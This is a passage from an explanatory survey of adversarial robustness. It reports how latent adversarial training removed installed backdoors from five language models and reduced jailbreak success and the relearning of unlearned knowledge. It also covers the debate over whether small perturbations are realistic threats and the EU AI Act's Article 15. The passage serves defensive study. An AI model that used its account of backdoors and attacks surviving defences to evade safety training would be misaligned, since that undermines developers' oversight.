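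Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used a targeted version. Write the model as g(f(x)), where f turns a prompt x into activations and g turns the activations into an answer. Each prompt comes with a good answer, y, and a bad one, b. Training repeats two steps:

1. Use PGD to find a perturbation δ of the activations, within a Euclidean budget, that makes L(g(f(x) + δ), b) as small as possible, so that the model is inclined to give the bad answer.
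2. Keep δ in place and change the weights to lower L(g(f(x) + δ), y), so that the model gives the good answer anyway.

Researchers perturbed four layers at once, spread evenly through the network, hoping to bring out a behaviour even if nobody knows the prompt that triggers it.

They tested this on five language models in which other researchers had installed backdoors. The training used only a rough idea of the harmful behaviour and no knowledge of the triggers. A reward model then scored the models' answers to prompts containing the trigger, giving safer answers higher scores. For one backdoor, the score was −12.9 at the start, −8.7 after ordinary training on preferred answers, and +2.7 when that training included the perturbations. Ordinary training left the score negative for all five and made one backdoor stronger. Training with the perturbations worked in every case, and the models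 scored less than one percentage point lower on a test of general knowledge than they did after ordinary training.

The method also helped models refuse harmful requests. Before training, the most successful attack on a model with 8 billion weights worked 48.8% of the time. Training on refusals reduced that attack's success rate to 13.5%. Adding perturbations to both the activations and the numbers that represent the input words reduced it to 6.8%, while the score on the knowledge test fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. On a 7-billion-weight model, this training needed over 700 times fewer passes through the network than a rival method that searches for attacks in the text itself.

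A third experiment tested unlearning, in which a developer tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Retraining the models on two examples, up to 20 times, restored an average of 74.7% of the lost performance. When the unlearning included latent adversarial training, the same retraining restored 59.9%, which is an improvement but still more than half.

Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that their method solves the problem Hubinger and colleagues found, but their evidence doesn't show this. They tested different backdoors, on models with fewer than 10 billion weights, and they knew roughly what behaviour to look for. They also found prompts by hand that still got past their defended model. They are more careful about the mechanism, saying that their results "support but do not yet confirm" the idea that the training removes the parts of the network behind a behaviour.

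### Whether small perturbations are a realistic threat

Much of the field's progress has come from studying changes too small to notice, and some researchers doubt that such changes have much to do with security. Gilmer, Adams, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that anyone who studies a set of rules for security reasons should describe at least one plausible situation in which an attacker would face them. It is hard to find such a situation for the rule that a change must be invisible. A spammer doesn't care whether the filter's owner could notice the padding, as long as the message arrives and the sales pitch is readable.

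In 2022 Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues from industry and universities summed up a related objection as "real attackers don't compute gradients". According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), they could not identify a real attacker who had done so. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about systems that detect intruders in network traffic. An outsider can't see such a system's gradients or freely send it queries. The traffic's features also depend on one another, so an attacker can't adjust them one at a time as with pixels. Simple changes that require no knowledge of the model are easier to make.

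*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examined published cases of supposedly real attacks, mostly from a list kept by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. Some of the attacks would not have achieved anything a real attacker wanted. In other cases, academics had attacked a working system without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to attack it. The paper proposes reducing the risk through the design of the whole system, which can be cheaper than making the model robust.

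Defenders of small-perturbation research reply that it provides a minimum test. Rando and colleagues call robustness to changes of limited size necessary but not sufficient. A classifier that fails when an attacker can make only invisible changes will also fail when the attacker can do more. The test also has clear rules and a score that others can check, which research on language models lacks. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives another reason for the research, which applies even when there is no attacker. A classifier can be more accurate than people on ordinary images and still do no better than random guessing on slightly altered ones, so robustness measures an aspect of progress that accuracy misses.

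The reply works for an attacker who can edit the input directly. It is weaker for one who can reach the system only through a camera, because the smallest perturbations may be lost in printing, at a distance or when the light changes. A car could fail a test that alters pixels directly and still be hard to fool from the roadside. The objection is also incomplete, because attackers who can succeed by cropping and blurring don't need gradients, so their current methods don't show what they would do if cropping and blurring stopped working.

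Rando and colleagues propose that a paper should state whether it studies a real security problem or tries to advance scientific understanding, a rule both sides could probably accept. Work on a real problem can be valuable even if success is hard to define, as long as the harm is clear, but work aimed at understanding needs a well-defined problem, even an artificial one.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

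The EU's AI Act treats adversarial examples, which it describes as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", as a cybersecurity matter. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems, including many of those used in hiring, credit scoring, education and border control, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. The Act uses "robustness" mainly for errors and faults that arise without an attacker. Under its cybersecurity requirements, providers must, where appropriate, take measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples, data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components and attacks on confidentiality.

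The article requires measures that suit the circumstances and the risks, but sets no perturbation budget or minimum accuracy under attack. It leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. A provider could therefore argue that limiting who can send inputs to a system protects it better than adversarial training does, and in some settings the provider would be right.

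Article 15 does not apply yet. Most high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the July 2026 amendment postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

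The article largely does not apply to road-sign recognition in cars, because vehicles have their own approval rules and lawmakers only have to take the Act's requirements into account when writing them. It covers a general-purpose chatbot only when the chatbot is part of a high-risk system. Since August 2025, Article 55 has separately required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing.
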